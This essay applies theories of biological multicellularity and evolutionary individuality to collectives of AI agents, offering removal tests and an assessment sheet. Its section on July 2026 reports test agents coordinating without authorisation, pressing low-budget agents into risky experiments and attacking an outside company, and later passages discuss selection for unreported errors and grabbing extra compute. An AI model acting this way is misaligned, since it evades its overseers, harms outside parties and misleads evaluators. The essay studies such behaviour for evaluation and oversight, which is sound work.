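Members usually lose their independence late in a transition. In *Ratcheting the evolution of multicellularity*, Libby and Ratcliff describe how cells form clusters, the clusters succeed or fail according to their traits, and the cells then gradually lose their autonomy as they come to rely on one another. Before the cells lose their autonomy, a change in the environment can break up the group, because cells that leave may do better than cells that stay. Afterward, cells that leave have no descendants.

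### The dispute over fitness decoupling

Some biologists have looked for evidence of this late stage in reproductive success. Michod and Aurora Nedelcu proposed in 2003 that a collective's fitness at first rises and falls with its members' fitness, but later becomes "decoupled" from it, so that the collective does better while its members do worse. On this view, the members transfer fitness to the collective. The bacterial mats that left more offspring while containing fewer cells seemed to be an example.

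Bourrat and colleagues proved that the fitness of members and the fitness of collectives can't diverge if biologists measure both over the same period and in the same conditions. Their model sorts collectives by size. In each time step, a collective may grow, shrink, stay the same size or die, and it may also found new collectives of the smallest size. The mix of sizes eventually settles, and the number of collectives then multiplies by the same factor, λ, in every step. Because the average size is now constant, the number of members also multiplies by λ. Fitness here means the long-run growth rate, which is the natural logarithm of λ for both.

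Suppose an old type of collective has 200 agents and leaves an average of 1.5 collectives a month later, counting itself if it survives. A new type has only 100 agents but leaves two collectives. If we start with one collective of each type, the numbers of agents are:

| Months | Agents in old-type collectives | Agents in new-type collectives |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 100 |
| 1 | 300 | 200 |
| 2 | 450 | 400 |
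| 3 | 675 | 800 |
| 10 | About 11,500 | 102,400 |

By the third month, the new type has more agents in total than the old type. Its agents and collectives both double every month, while those of the old type grow by 50%. Someone who counted only the agents in a single collective would wrongly conclude that the new type had sacrificed its members. The bacterial experiment was misleading in a similar way, because the researchers measured the success of mats over a full generation but that of cells over only part of one. Following the cells through a whole cycle was practically impossible.

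The proof assumes that the distribution of collective sizes becomes stable. If collectives could grow forever, members could multiply faster than collectives. Bourrat and colleagues consider this unrealistic for organisms, but it is easier to imagine with software. An operator who starts with 1,000 agents in ten collectives and adds 10% more agents to each collective every month will have more than 3,100 agents after a year, but still only ten collectives. An investigator should therefore check that collectives have stopped growing before comparing how fast members and collectives multiply.

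Michod and Deborah Shelton have since restated the idea in terms of "counterfactual fitness", the fitness that members would have without the effects of the group. Counterfactual fitness can fall while the collective's fitness rises. Bourrat and colleagues accept that it is useful for detecting trade-offs, but they object to calling the change a transfer, because a hypothetical quantity can't move from one level to another. We want this hypothetical quantity for a test of dependence because it describes how an agent would do alone.

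### Traits and broken trade-offs

Bourrat and colleagues recommend tracking traits rather than fitness, especially trade-offs, where an organism can improve one ability only by losing some of another. In cyanobacteria, for example, photosynthesis releases oxygen, which disables the enzyme that many of them use to fix nitrogen from the air. Some single-celled species therefore photosynthesise during the day and fix nitrogen at night. *Anabaena oscillarioides*, which grows as a chain of cells, does both at once. Specialised cells fix the nitrogen and exchange it for carbon compounds that the other cells make, so the chain avoids a trade-off that still limits each cell.

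In this account of a transition, groups form and selection then improves them within the old trade-off. This phase is quick because mutations that raise one trait and lower another are common. Mutations that improve both traits are rarer, so the phase that depends on them comes later and is slower. A member's ability to live alone may decline during the quick phase, but it need not decline further in the slow one and may even recover. A biologist who looked only for a decline in that ability could miss the more important change.

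Suppose a lone agent with a fixed budget can attempt either 40 tasks at 75% accuracy or 20 at 95%. A collective that moves its agents from the first setting to the second has only chosen a different point on the trade-off between number of tasks and accuracy. If its agents each attempt 40 tasks at 95% accuracy on the same budget, the collective has broken the trade-off. Organisms also break trade-offs without any transition, so breaking one is evidence of a transition only if the improvement depends on being in a collective. If no trade-off has been broken, the transition may still be at an early stage.

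### Ratchets

Group living can lower fitness when conditions don't favor it. *Stabilizing multicellularity through ratcheting* (Libby, Conlin and colleagues, 2016) describes multicellular yeast that had about 10% lower fitness than single cells once researchers stopped selecting for fast sinking, and a green alga that forms colonies when it detects a predator. When the predator is absent, single cells displace the colonies. A group that lasts through such changes needs something to stop its members from returning to life on their own.

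Libby and colleagues call a trait that has this effect a ratchet. One kind makes solitary life less rewarding. In the main version of their model, grouped and solitary cells start with a fitness of 1 in the conditions that suit them and 0.9 in the conditions that don't. A mutation might, for example, add 0.03 to a grouped cell's fitness when conditions favour groups. It would then add a fifth of that, 0.006, when conditions favour solitary life, and subtract 0.03 from the fitness of any descendant that goes back to living alone.

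| Ratchet mutations | Grouped cell, when conditions favour solitary life | Solitary descendant, same conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.906 | 0.970 |
| 2 | 0.912 | 0.940 |
| 3 | 0.918 | 0.910 |

After three such mutations, grouped cells do better even in conditions that used to favour living alone. Libby and colleagues suggest that mutual dependence is an extreme case, in which a cell that leaves can't survive.

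Another kind of ratchet makes cells return to solitary life less often, for instance because they have lost a gene that solitary cells need. In simulations with constant conditions that favoured groups, the chance that a cell switched between solitary and group life fell from 1 in 10 per reproduction to about 1 in 1,000. The two kinds of ratchet reinforce each other. When conditions alternated every ten generations and each type had a 10% disadvantage in the conditions that favoured the other, populations grew fastest if about 20% of reproductions produced a switch. Once the grouped cells' disadvantage fell to 7%, the switching rate that gave the fastest growth was below one in a million.

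When Libby and colleagues raised the initial disadvantage in their model from 10% to 50%, ratchets made no visible difference over the simulated period. The model also doesn't track which cells belong to which group. A ratchet would harm some organisms, such as the slime mould *Dictyostelium*, which needs its free-living amoebae to colonise new places.

Division of labour can also make it harder for members to return to living alone. In *Division of labor promotes the entrenchment of multicellularity*, Conlin, Goldsby and colleagues (2023) studied digital groups whose cells had split into founders and workers because work damaged inherited information. A cell that went back to living alone had to do both jobs again and tended to have low fitness.

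The life cycle also affects how easily members come to depend on the collective. In the mathematical models in *Microbial evolution in changing environments* (Conlin, 2018), ratchet mutations spread far more easily in clonal groups that had no lasting single-cell stage. A swarm would resemble these groups if one fork founded each collective and started its partners immediately, so that no agent worked alone for long. Agents in such a swarm might come to leave all checking to a reviewer, which saves time while there is a reviewer but lets every error through when an agent works alone.

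### What snowflake yeast can and can't show

Snowflake yeast is baker's yeast whose daughter cells stay attached to their mothers, forming branched clusters. According to *Origins of multicellular evolvability in snowflake yeast*, a single mutation can produce this form, which can evolve from single cells in as little as seven days. When the tension between its cells becomes too great, a cluster breaks and the pieces grow into new clusters.

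*De novo evolution of macroscopic multicellularity* (Bozdag, Zamani-Dahaj and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which researchers grew 15 populations of this yeast and each day kept the clusters that sank fastest, which favoured large ones. After 600 rounds, or about 3,000 generations, clusters in the ten populations that used oxygen were still microscopic, but all five populations that lived without oxygen had clusters visible to the naked eye. In those five, the average cluster radius had grown from 16 to 434 micrometres, a roughly 20,000-fold increase in volume, and the number of cells per cluster had grown from around 100 to about 450,000. These clusters had started out weaker than gelatin and were now as tough as wood. Their cells had become longer and their branches had tangled together, so a cluster could hold together even when some of the bonds between cells broke.

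However, a group can become larger and tougher without its members coming to depend on it, and a trait can last a long time without a ratchet. In *Genome duplication in a long-term multicellularity evolution experiment*, Tong, Datta and colleagues (2025) followed ten of the populations for 1,000 days, or about 5,000 generations. Within 50 days, yeast with four copies of each chromosome instead of two had become dominant in all ten. The extra copies made the cells, and therefore the clusters, larger. These copies persisted for the next 950 days, although yeast normally loses them within a few hundred generations.

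To test whether the yeast could leave this state, the researchers reversed the selection. They started four populations from each of ten evolved strains and grew them for 70 days on solid plates, where smaller clusters do better. Most populations evolved smaller clusters. In 22 of the 40, the yeast lost some of its extra DNA, and nine of these returned to nearly the original amount. Selection for size had maintained the extra DNA. Agents may likewise keep a habit through many rounds of copying only because the operator still rewards it.

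Other yeast has returned fully to single cells. *Historical effects during experimental evolution of multicellularity in Saccharomyces cerevisiae* describes populations that evolved multicellularity and then lost it when researchers moved them to a spatially structured environment. In *Disadvantages and benefits of evolved unicellularity versus multicellularity in budding yeast*, researchers let the clumps in each culture sink and bred from the cells still floating near the top, which turned a clumping strain into one that lived as single cells. But Conlin reports in *The entrenchment of multicellularity* that both kinds of ratchet have contributed to entrenchment within a relatively short time in experiments with snowflake yeast and digital organisms. Together, these experiments suggest that dependence can begin early but takes much longer to become complete.

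### Removing an agent from its collective

The most direct test is to remove a member. When researchers isolated the Avida programs that had evolved to divide up tasks, the programs could no longer copy themselves. An agent removed from a collective loses both its partners and the shared notebook, so the investigator needs to test the loss of each separately.

Suppose the investigator freezes a copy of the notebook and picks new tasks whose answers the notebook doesn't contain. A lone agent with a blank notebook solves 40% of the tasks, a lone agent with the finished notebook solves 68%, and the full collective with the same notebook solves 70%. The agent therefore depends mostly on stored information and hardly on its partners, since the notebook accounts for 28 points of the collective's 30-point advantage over an agent with a blank notebook, and working together accounts for the other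 2.

The split could look different if the investigator removed the two in the other order, so it is worth running a fourth condition, a full collective that starts with a blank notebook:

| | Blank notebook | Finished notebook |
|---|---|---|
| Lone agent | 40% | 68% |
| Collective of 100 agents | 45% | 70% |

Partners add 5 points without the notebook and 2 points with it. The notebook adds 28 points for a lone agent and 25 for the collective. In this case the notebook matters much more than the partners by either measure. If the lone agent with the notebook had solved only 45%, the partners would have added 25 points instead of 2, and the agent would depend heavily on them.

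All four conditions must use the same total amount of computing per task, because extra attempts can look like cooperation. A lone agent that solves 40% of tasks on one attempt would solve 78% if it had three independent attempts and could recognise a correct answer. Three such agents that never communicated would do just as well with one attempt each. So if the collective uses three million tokens on a task, the lone agent should be allowed three million too.

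Giving a lone agent as much total computing as the collective ignores deadlines, though. If all 10,000 of the agents that OpenAI used on the Navier–Stokes problem had run for the full 88 hours, one agent working at the same speed would have needed about 100 years to do as much. An agent that could finish a job alone with unlimited time could still depend on its partners to finish it by a deadline. The investigator should therefore report results with and without the deadline that the collective normally faces.

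A 2-point difference is also hard to measure. With 1,000 separate tasks in each condition, chance typically shifts the measured difference between 68% and 70% by about 2 points. The investigator could be confident that the notebook helps, but not that the partners do.

The figures so far measure task performance, while the dependence condition used by West and colleagues concerns reproduction. The operator's copying rule links the two by making reproduction depend on performance. Suppose the operator keeps and copies any agent or collective that solves at least 60% of its tasks. A lone agent without the notebook would disappear, but one with the notebook would pass and could start its own lineage. All it needs from the collective is a copy of the notebook, which is easy to make. A more direct test would be to run lone agents under the usual copying rule for several rounds and count their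 descendants.

A frozen notebook can go out of date, however. Three months later, it might bring a lone agent to only 54%, while the collective has kept its own notebook current and still solves 70%. The agent would then depend on whoever maintains the notes. To test whether maintaining them takes a collective, the investigator can let a lone agent update its own copy with the same computing budget. If the agent's score stays near 68%, its partners were convenient but not necessary.

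### Evidence from groups of agents

*TerraLingua* comes close to removing only the library. Its agents live in a simulated world where they gather energy, reproduce, die and leave behind written artifacts that others can build on. In one condition, agents could not reuse artifacts but still had neighbours. *TerraLingua* concludes that lasting artifacts support cooperation, informal norms, and more complex behaviour and culture. This fits the idea that agents draw on stored information, but it does not show that they depend on it. Counting how many offspring the agents leave with and without artifacts would be a much closer test of dependence.

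Evidence from outside the laboratory is weaker. In *The Mechanics of a Swarm*, Lütje (2026) analysed one of the public wikis where agents under test had left answers for one another. Lütje sorted usernames into probable cohorts and could trace the progress of 510 of them on the test. Cohorts that coordinated more did not reliably get further. This held even for the few whose writing showed they had received an answer in advance. Sharing should help most in this setting, because all of these agents could share answers to identical questions.

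Coordination could still have helped, despite this result. Lütje could see progress only when agents wrote about it in a recognisable form, and had no record of which answers were correct. Too few cohorts were known to have received an answer to rule out a sizeable benefit. The wiki operator's log doesn't resolve this, because a page request doesn't prove that an agent received the page or used it. Measuring dependence would require the test's own records and some agents without access to the wiki.

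Comparisons between teams and single agents also show little sign that members depend strongly on the group. Lütje cites a controlled study in which teams often had no advantage over a fairly matched single agent, and a study of team failures in which gains on popular benchmarks were often minimal. SwarmWorld's isolated agents were also competitive when judged on the single best device. Most of these comparisons measure performance on set tasks, so they are weaker evidence about long projects in which a group builds on its own earlier work.

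The size of the group may also matter. Another study that Lütje cites found that notes left in a shared environment worked better than private memory only when there were enough of them and the agents could interpret them. A removal test on 10 agents may therefore give a different result from one on 1,000.

### Measuring wholeness with information theory

Some researchers look for signs in a group's behaviour that it is a single whole, without removing anything from it. *The information theory of individuality* (Krakauer et al., 2020) treats an individual as something that carries information from its past into its future. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) uses related measures to look for information that a group of agents has together but its members don't have separately.

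Information is measured in bits, and one bit is enough to specify the result of a fair coin toss. Suppose two agents each vote yes or no at random, and the collective publishes a result only if the votes match. If we know only one agent's vote, the chance that the collective will publish is still 50%. If we know both, we know whether it will publish. The two votes together therefore provide one bit of information about whether the collective will publish, although either vote alone provides none. Information theorists call this synergy.

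Such measures can reveal coordination that nobody designed, and can help investigators decide where to draw a collective's boundary. But synergy doesn't show that the members depend on the collective, since both voters might be able to work and multiply alone. Agents can also predict one another's behaviour without interacting, because they run on the same weights or read the same schedule. To test whether they are interacting, the investigator can replace a partner's live messages with messages recorded in another run. If the measure hardly changes, the agents were not responding to each other.

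A high persistence score can mislead in the same way. If ten collectives have ten different notebooks that never change, we can predict tomorrow's notebook exactly from today's. When all ten are equally likely, this gives a score of about 3.3 bits. Ten archives that no agent ever opened would score the same. A collective could also score highly on every measure and, like a mule, leave no offspring. A high score is a good reason to run the removal test, but not a substitute for it.

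### Why frozen weights keep the change reversible

When cells adapt to life in a group, their genomes change. Agents in most current collectives have fixed weights, so, as *TerraLingua* points out, greater complexity has to come from changes in their shared environment. Suppose the collective in the removal test works for a year and its notebook grows tenfold. A fork with the same weights, a fresh context and a blank notebook will still solve about 40% of the original tasks, as it did on the first day, because nothing the collective learned has made it worse at working alone.

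A ratchet could still form outside the weights. The operator might delete the software that lets an agent run alone, or reorganise every job so that it needs five agents with different permissions. An agent started under those conditions could not simply leave. But an engineer could probably reverse these changes in days, while a cell that has lost a gene has no comparable way to restore it.

Training inside collectives could change this. If a developer trained the weights on work done with partners and rewarded only the collective's result, the model might lose skills that its partners always supplied. Suppose the collective's score rises from 70% to 80% after such training, while the score of a lone agent with a blank notebook falls from 40% to 25%. The lone agent's decline is the kind of ratchet that makes solitary life less rewarding, and clearing its context would not undo it. Training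 separate versions of a model for separate roles, as was done for one swarm of web-searching agents, could make each version even more dependent on its partners.

Such training need not make lone agents worse. Suppose the lone agent improves from solving 40% of the operator's tasks to 50%, and the collective from 70% to 90%. The gap has widened from 30 points to 40, yet no agent has lost an ability. Whether agents have become more dependent also depends on how well they must perform to survive. If the operator still copies anything that solves 45% of the tasks, lone agents can now survive when they couldn't before, but not if competition has raised the threshold to 85%.

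Even a ratchet in the weights may be reversible, because a developer can store the old weights and run them again. An agent restored this way would regain the skills it needs to work alone, though it might struggle to read a notebook that later agents had written in their own shorthand. An investigator should find out which earlier weights still exist and run the removal test on both those and the current weights.

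## Putting the tests together: worked assessments

After running all four tests, an investigator still has to combine the results into a verdict. For each test, the sheet below lists what to observe, what counts as weak and strong evidence, and the most common mistake.

### The assessment sheet

| Test | What to observe | Weak evidence | Strong evidence | Commonest misreading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
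| Collective reproduction | Which collective founded which, and how parents and daughters score | The collective grows, or similar groups keep appearing | Daughters still resemble their own parents after working separately | A shared name |
| Suppressed competition | How many copies each member leaves, and which habits the copies inherit | Members are polite and rarely quarrel | Over many rounds, no inherited habit earns a member more copies than its neighbours | Common weights |
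| Division of labour | Which members found daughters, and which members could | Members keep to different tasks | Founders come from a reserved line, and workers can't join it | Human-assigned roles |
| Dependence | How lone members score and multiply, with and without the notebook | A team beats one agent | Lone members leave no descendants, even with the notebook and equal computing | Fluent teamwork |

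A shared name is a poor guide to descent because agents can pick it up by reading. Some of the OpenAI test agents that pooled their findings in July 2026 called themselves a swarm, and *When models identify as a swarm* suggests that this identity could have spread through their message board. The word "evolve" is also misleading. *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (2026) counts a collective as evolving whenever its roles change or one agent's model, memory, tools or prompts change. By that definition, correcting a spelling mistake in one prompt is evolution, although nothing has reproduced.

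Agents with the same weights may have different interests. In the online discussion of *The Artificial Self*, one contributor argues that agents coordinate easily mainly when someone has designed them to work on the same task. A shopper's agent and a shop's sales agents could all run on the same model and still bargain against each other.

Assigned roles count as reproductive roles only if the records of descent match them. If an operator labels one agent "founder" and 99 "workers" but later copies whichever agent scores best, the labels have no effect on who leaves descendants.

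Fluent teamwork has ordinary explanations. In *Organizing Intelligence*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) model how well AI agents and people work together in firms. They note that copies of one model can hand over their complete working state and pursue the same objective, which people can't do, though they also cite evidence that coordination among today's agents often fails. In their illustrative example, output per worker peaks at a firm size of 1.75 ÷ (1 − *c*) − 1, where *c* measures how well members coordinate. A firm with *c* = 0.75 does best with six members, and one with *c* = 0.983 does best with about 100. A collective of 100 forks could therefore be the right size for its work without ever having founded another collective.

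### Why the results don't add up to a score

Adding up marks from the four tests can mislead, because high marks on the others can outweigh a zero for reproduction. Suppose each test is marked out of 10. One group of agents has worked very well for years but has never founded another group, so it gets 0 for reproduction and 9 on each of the other tests. A second group gets 7 for reproduction, 7 for suppressed competition, and 4 on each of the other two. The first group has the higher total, 27 to 22, but it has no offspring for selection to act on. Its high marks reflect good organisation, which a sterile mule also has.

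Multiplying the marks would correctly give the first group zero. It would also give zero to a collective that reproduced faithfully and had no internal competition, but whose members all did the same work. That would be wrong because division of labour is supporting evidence, not a requirement.

The investigator should apply the tests in order, starting with whether whole collectives reproduce and pass on their traits. If they don't, the verdict is "organised group, no transition", whatever the other results. If they do, the collective counts as more of an individual the more it suppresses competition among its members, and the dependence test shows whether the transition is complete.

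Schönfeldt gives a shorter list of conditions for a transition between different kinds of individual, such as people and AI agents. The members must be bound to one another, their collectives must form lines of parents and offspring, and greater dependence must make membership more advantageous. An ordinary firm can meet the first and third conditions for a century but still fail the second because it has no offspring.

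### Four versions of the running example

Suppose the operator of the ten collectives changes the rules three times. Each collective has 100 forks and its own notebook. At the start, half the agents in each collective are contributors, which test each note before writing it down.

Under the original rules, the agents share a notebook but earn separate rewards. Each month the operator refills the 100 places in each collective with copies of its current agents, chosen by individual score. Testing notes takes time, so a contributor leaves nine copies for every ten left by a non-contributor. After ten months, contributors have fallen from 50% of the agents to 26%. No collective has founded another, so the assessment stops at the first test. The agents are evolving, and the notebook is probably getting worse as a result.

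The operator then gives every agent equal compute, draws lots to decide which ones to copy, and has a reviewer check each note before it enters the notebook. The reviewer also rejects notes in which agents recommend copying themselves. Chance still changes the contributors' share by about five percentage points in a typical month, but the share is as likely to rise as to fall. The collectives now do very well on suppressed competition, but the verdict doesn't change because none of them has reproduced. Clarke's scale is undefined here because there is no selection within or between the collectives, which makes the between-collective share zero divided by zero.

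Next, the operator stops copying single agents and instead copies whole collectives according to performance. Suppose the ten collectives score 55, 60, 65, up to 100, for an average of 77.5. The operator closes the two worst and copies the two best, including their notebooks, while the surviving collectives keep their scores. If the daughters inherited nothing useful, they would score 77.5 on average, and the overall average would still rise to 81.5 because the two worst collectives were gone. With the slope of 0.48 from the earlier heredity example, the daughters would average about 87.1 and the overall average would reach 83.4, so only 1.9 points of the 5.9-point gain would come from heredity. Rising scores are therefore weak evidence that collectives pass on their traits, and the investigator has to compare daughters with their own parents.

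These collectives pass the tests of reproduction, as long as the operator keeps copying them, and of suppressed competition, because an agent's lineage can grow only if its whole collective is copied. But every agent is a founder, so there is no reproductive division of labour. Dependence is harder to judge, because the agents could still work and multiply alone if the operator let them.

Finally, the operator founds each new collective from one agent and a digest of 200 notes, and trains the model on work done inside collectives. A full collective now solves 80% of its tasks, while a lone agent with the finished notebook solves 30%. The operator copies only what solves at least 60%, so a lone agent leaves no descendants.

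The founding agent can't do the work alone either, so it has to start its partners before the first task arrives. A fair test of a seed is whether it grows into a working collective. Growing from one agent to 100 means making 99 copies. If one copy in 1,000 picks up a habit of grabbing extra compute, about 9% of new collectives will contain at least one agent with that habit at full size. The rest will have none, so selection among collectives can act against the habit before it becomes common.

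The table applies the four definitions of an individual to each version.

| Version | West and colleagues | Queller and Strassmann | Clarke | Wilmsen and Kost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared notebook, separate rewards | Not an individual | Partly an organism | Not an individual | Type IV |
| Equal compute, reviewed notes | Not an individual: agents still multiply separately | Close to an organism | Not an individual: collectives have no offspring | Type IV |
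| Whole collectives copied by performance | Unclear: only the operator's rule stops agents from multiplying alone | Organism | Individual to a high degree while the rule lasts | No clear type |
| Small seeds, dependent members | Individual | Organism | Individual to a high degree | Type VI |

The definitions disagree most about the two middle versions. In the first, equal compute and reviewed notes remove most of the conflict between agents. This nearly satisfies Queller and Strassmann's definition, but not definitions that require the collective to have offspring. In the second, agents are copied only as whole collectives, which satisfies Clarke's definition. It's unclear whether this meets West and colleagues' dependence condition, since the operator could cancel the copying rule at any time. Wilmsen and Kost have no type for this version, because the agents can each work alone but reproduce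 only together.

The last version qualifies under all four definitions if we allow them to cover machines, but three doubts remain. Notes could still compete for the 200 places in the digest in ways that harm the collective. If the operator has kept the old weights, the agents could regain their independence. And if any worker can become a founder, the collective still lacks a germ line, although this matters less than the other two.

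### The OpenAI agents of July 2026

In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI was testing separately began to exchange messages and pool their findings without authorisation, which led to an attack on an outside company. Researchers from the evaluation organisation METR and the safety group Redwood Research then studied the agents' records. Their paper, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), reports more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days.

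The group had a coordinator, which took over from an earlier agent. The earlier agent, which started the message board, was stuck on an impossible task and asked for help. About ten hours later, a newer agent with the same task arrived, and the first agent gave it a dossier of work in progress. The successor assigned jobs to hundreds of other agents, many of which passed work on. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Of 30 agents they sampled at random, nine had received work that could be traced back to it.

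Some of the other agents acted as recruiters. They looked for agents with little computing budget left and pressed them to run experiments that might ruin those agents' own tests. Graber (2026), in *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety*, describes three tiers of agents: about a dozen made the main discoveries, about a hundred repeated and packaged them, and roughly 700 used the results.

The agents also developed rules, using words such as "HOLD" and "VETO" to stop one another from interfering with shared work, according to the detailed report from METR (2026). In one team, the agent responsible for a shared file stopped responding. A teammate announced a countdown, heard no objection and replaced the missing file. When the first agent returned, it thanked the teammate. In other cases the rules failed. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan and then went ahead,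 and another complained that someone had overwritten its work despite a hold.

This organisation is impressive but fails the first test. OpenAI launched the agents, and the group grew when more of them found the board. OpenAI had started the successor separately, so it was not the first agent's offspring. The dossier it received let the work continue within one group, as a departing manager's files would.

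Activity fell sharply as runs ended. All the central coordinators the investigators identified for the largest joint effort had gone by the morning of 12 July. The board outlasted them, and METR reports that a later wave of agents found it and adopted the first wave's way of signing messages to prove who had sent them. The later agents inherited a convention through a shared store, but the group didn't reproduce, because there was still only one board.

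Similar groups can also appear without any line of descent. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), researchers recreated the start of the episode with fresh agents, half of which could not finish their tasks. One configuration line listing a shared message board was enough for agents to begin coordinating on it. The new group resembled the old one because it formed in similar circumstances.

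The other three tests add detail but can't change the verdict. Some agents gave up their own runs for the group, but none of them had offspring to lose, so these sacrifices don't measure selection among them and are weaker evidence of suppressed competition than they seem. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of passing its test and gives it up to raise the chances of 300 others by one percentage point each. The group expects to gain three passes and lose 0.02, but a pass is not a copy of an agent. Many volunteers also thought they had already failed, and the agent that first proposed one kind of risky experiment withdrew its own attempt minutes before submitting its task because it judged the risk to itself too high.

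There was some division of labour, since the coordinators and recruiters had distinct jobs, but none of them founded new groups. Wijk and colleagues think that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have matched some of the group's results alone, which is some evidence of dependence. But every agent could run without the group, as OpenAI had intended.

Acting in unison is weak evidence too. Of the 533 agents active on the board at the height of the largest joint effort, more than 90% quickly joined it. Graber argues that the agents needn't have been following one another. Suppose 500 agents will each join an effort once they think it has at least a 30% chance of helping them, and a public message raises everyone's estimate from 20% to 40%. All 500 would join at once, even if none of them could see what the others did.

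Newport points out in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?* that the reasoning a model writes down doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer, so an agent that wrote "We should obey collective" may not have acted for that reason. This doesn't affect the verdict on reproduction, which depends on who started the agents and whether the group founded another group.

### Swarm, tribe or organisation

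Commentators have described the July group in several other ways, most of which are compatible with the evolutionary verdict because they concern different questions.

"Swarm" is the loosest term. In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (2026), Ben Bariach and Harry Law use "unruly swarms" for populations whose interactions produce behaviour that nobody could predict by aligning each agent separately. The July agents fit this description well, but so would a crowd of unrelated agents that met once and left no successors.

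The psychologist Michael Morris (2026) prefers the word "tribe" to "swarm". *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students* argues that members of a swarm react to their neighbours, as birds in a flock do, whereas members of a tribe share a culture. A tribe's members imitate their peers, make sacrifices for shared ideals and maintain institutions that give the group continuity. The agents signed their messages and reused earlier conventions, which supports calling the group a tribe. A tribe could also reproduce by splitting into two groups that each kept the parent's customs and then developed separately, but the July group never did this.

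Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* states that the agents "built an organization", and the evidence for this is the strongest of the three, since the group had coordinators, delegated work and rules for shared property. Grinbaum (2026) argues more cautiously in *The Hermon Moment* that the group was more than a collection of individuals, because its conventions and projects survived changes of membership and agents treated its requests as reasons to act. But Grinbaum does not consider it a full corporate agent, because it had porous boundaries and no unified procedure for making decisions.

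Whether a group counts as a single agent is another separate question. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) call a group a collective agent when we can predict what it does by treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed. One of their examples is a learning system with two parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates how good they are. Neither part aims directly at the true reward, but the two together behave as if they did. Such a pair can be one agent in their sense without reproducing, and a collective could reproduce and evolve as a unit while behaving too erratically for anyone to predict its actions from a goal.

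### What a positive verdict would change

Some precautions make sense for any group of interacting agents, even one that is not an evolutionary individual. The July group was not one and still did serious harm. Anthropic warns that quirks that are harmless in single agents might combine into unwanted results across many. *Just aware enough* (2026) observes that tests on individual drones reveal little about what a swarm can do, but that treating every collection of components as one agent may hide important differences. Evaluators should therefore test both the agents and the group.

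A positive verdict gives evaluators a reason to test later generations as well. Suppose an operator copies the collectives that report the fewest errors. Some report few because they make few, and others because they leave errors unreported. If the second kind becomes more common, the share of errors that collectives report might fall by 3% of its current value each generation. A first collective that reported 95% of its errors would then have tenth-generation descendants that report only about 70%, and an evaluation of the first collective would no longer describe them. Evaluators would need to know the copying rule, work out which habits it favours and test for those habits in the daughters.

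A small seed makes inspection easier. At 30 seconds per note, a person could read a digest of 200 notes in 100 minutes, while a full notebook of 10,000 would take 83 hours. The evaluator should still grow a test collective from the digest, because notes that look harmless can have unexpected effects once 100 agents act on them.

Operators would need to correct or shut down the lineage, because switching off one misbehaving agent achieves little if the notebook or the founding agent will produce more like it. Suppose a harmful instruction enters one digest, and every collective founds two daughters before it closes. Three generations later, eight collectives carry the instruction. The operator would need records of descent to find them all, and would have to correct any stored seeds as well as the running agents. In the July case, later agents picked up conventions from a board whose first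 members had gone, so there is reason to check the shared store even after a negative verdict.

Operators would also have to be careful with rewards. If an operator rewarded the best agent in each collective by making extra copies of it, selection among the members would restart, and the operator would have to repeat the assessment.

Counting as an evolutionary individual would not by itself make a collective dangerous. Boudry argues that the danger depends partly on who controls reproduction. According to HUN-REN, Müller and colleagues recommend that humans keep complete, centralised control over the reproduction of AI systems. An operator of collectives that grow from seeds could apply this by requiring a person to approve every new collective, and by giving no agent the permissions needed to start one on its own.
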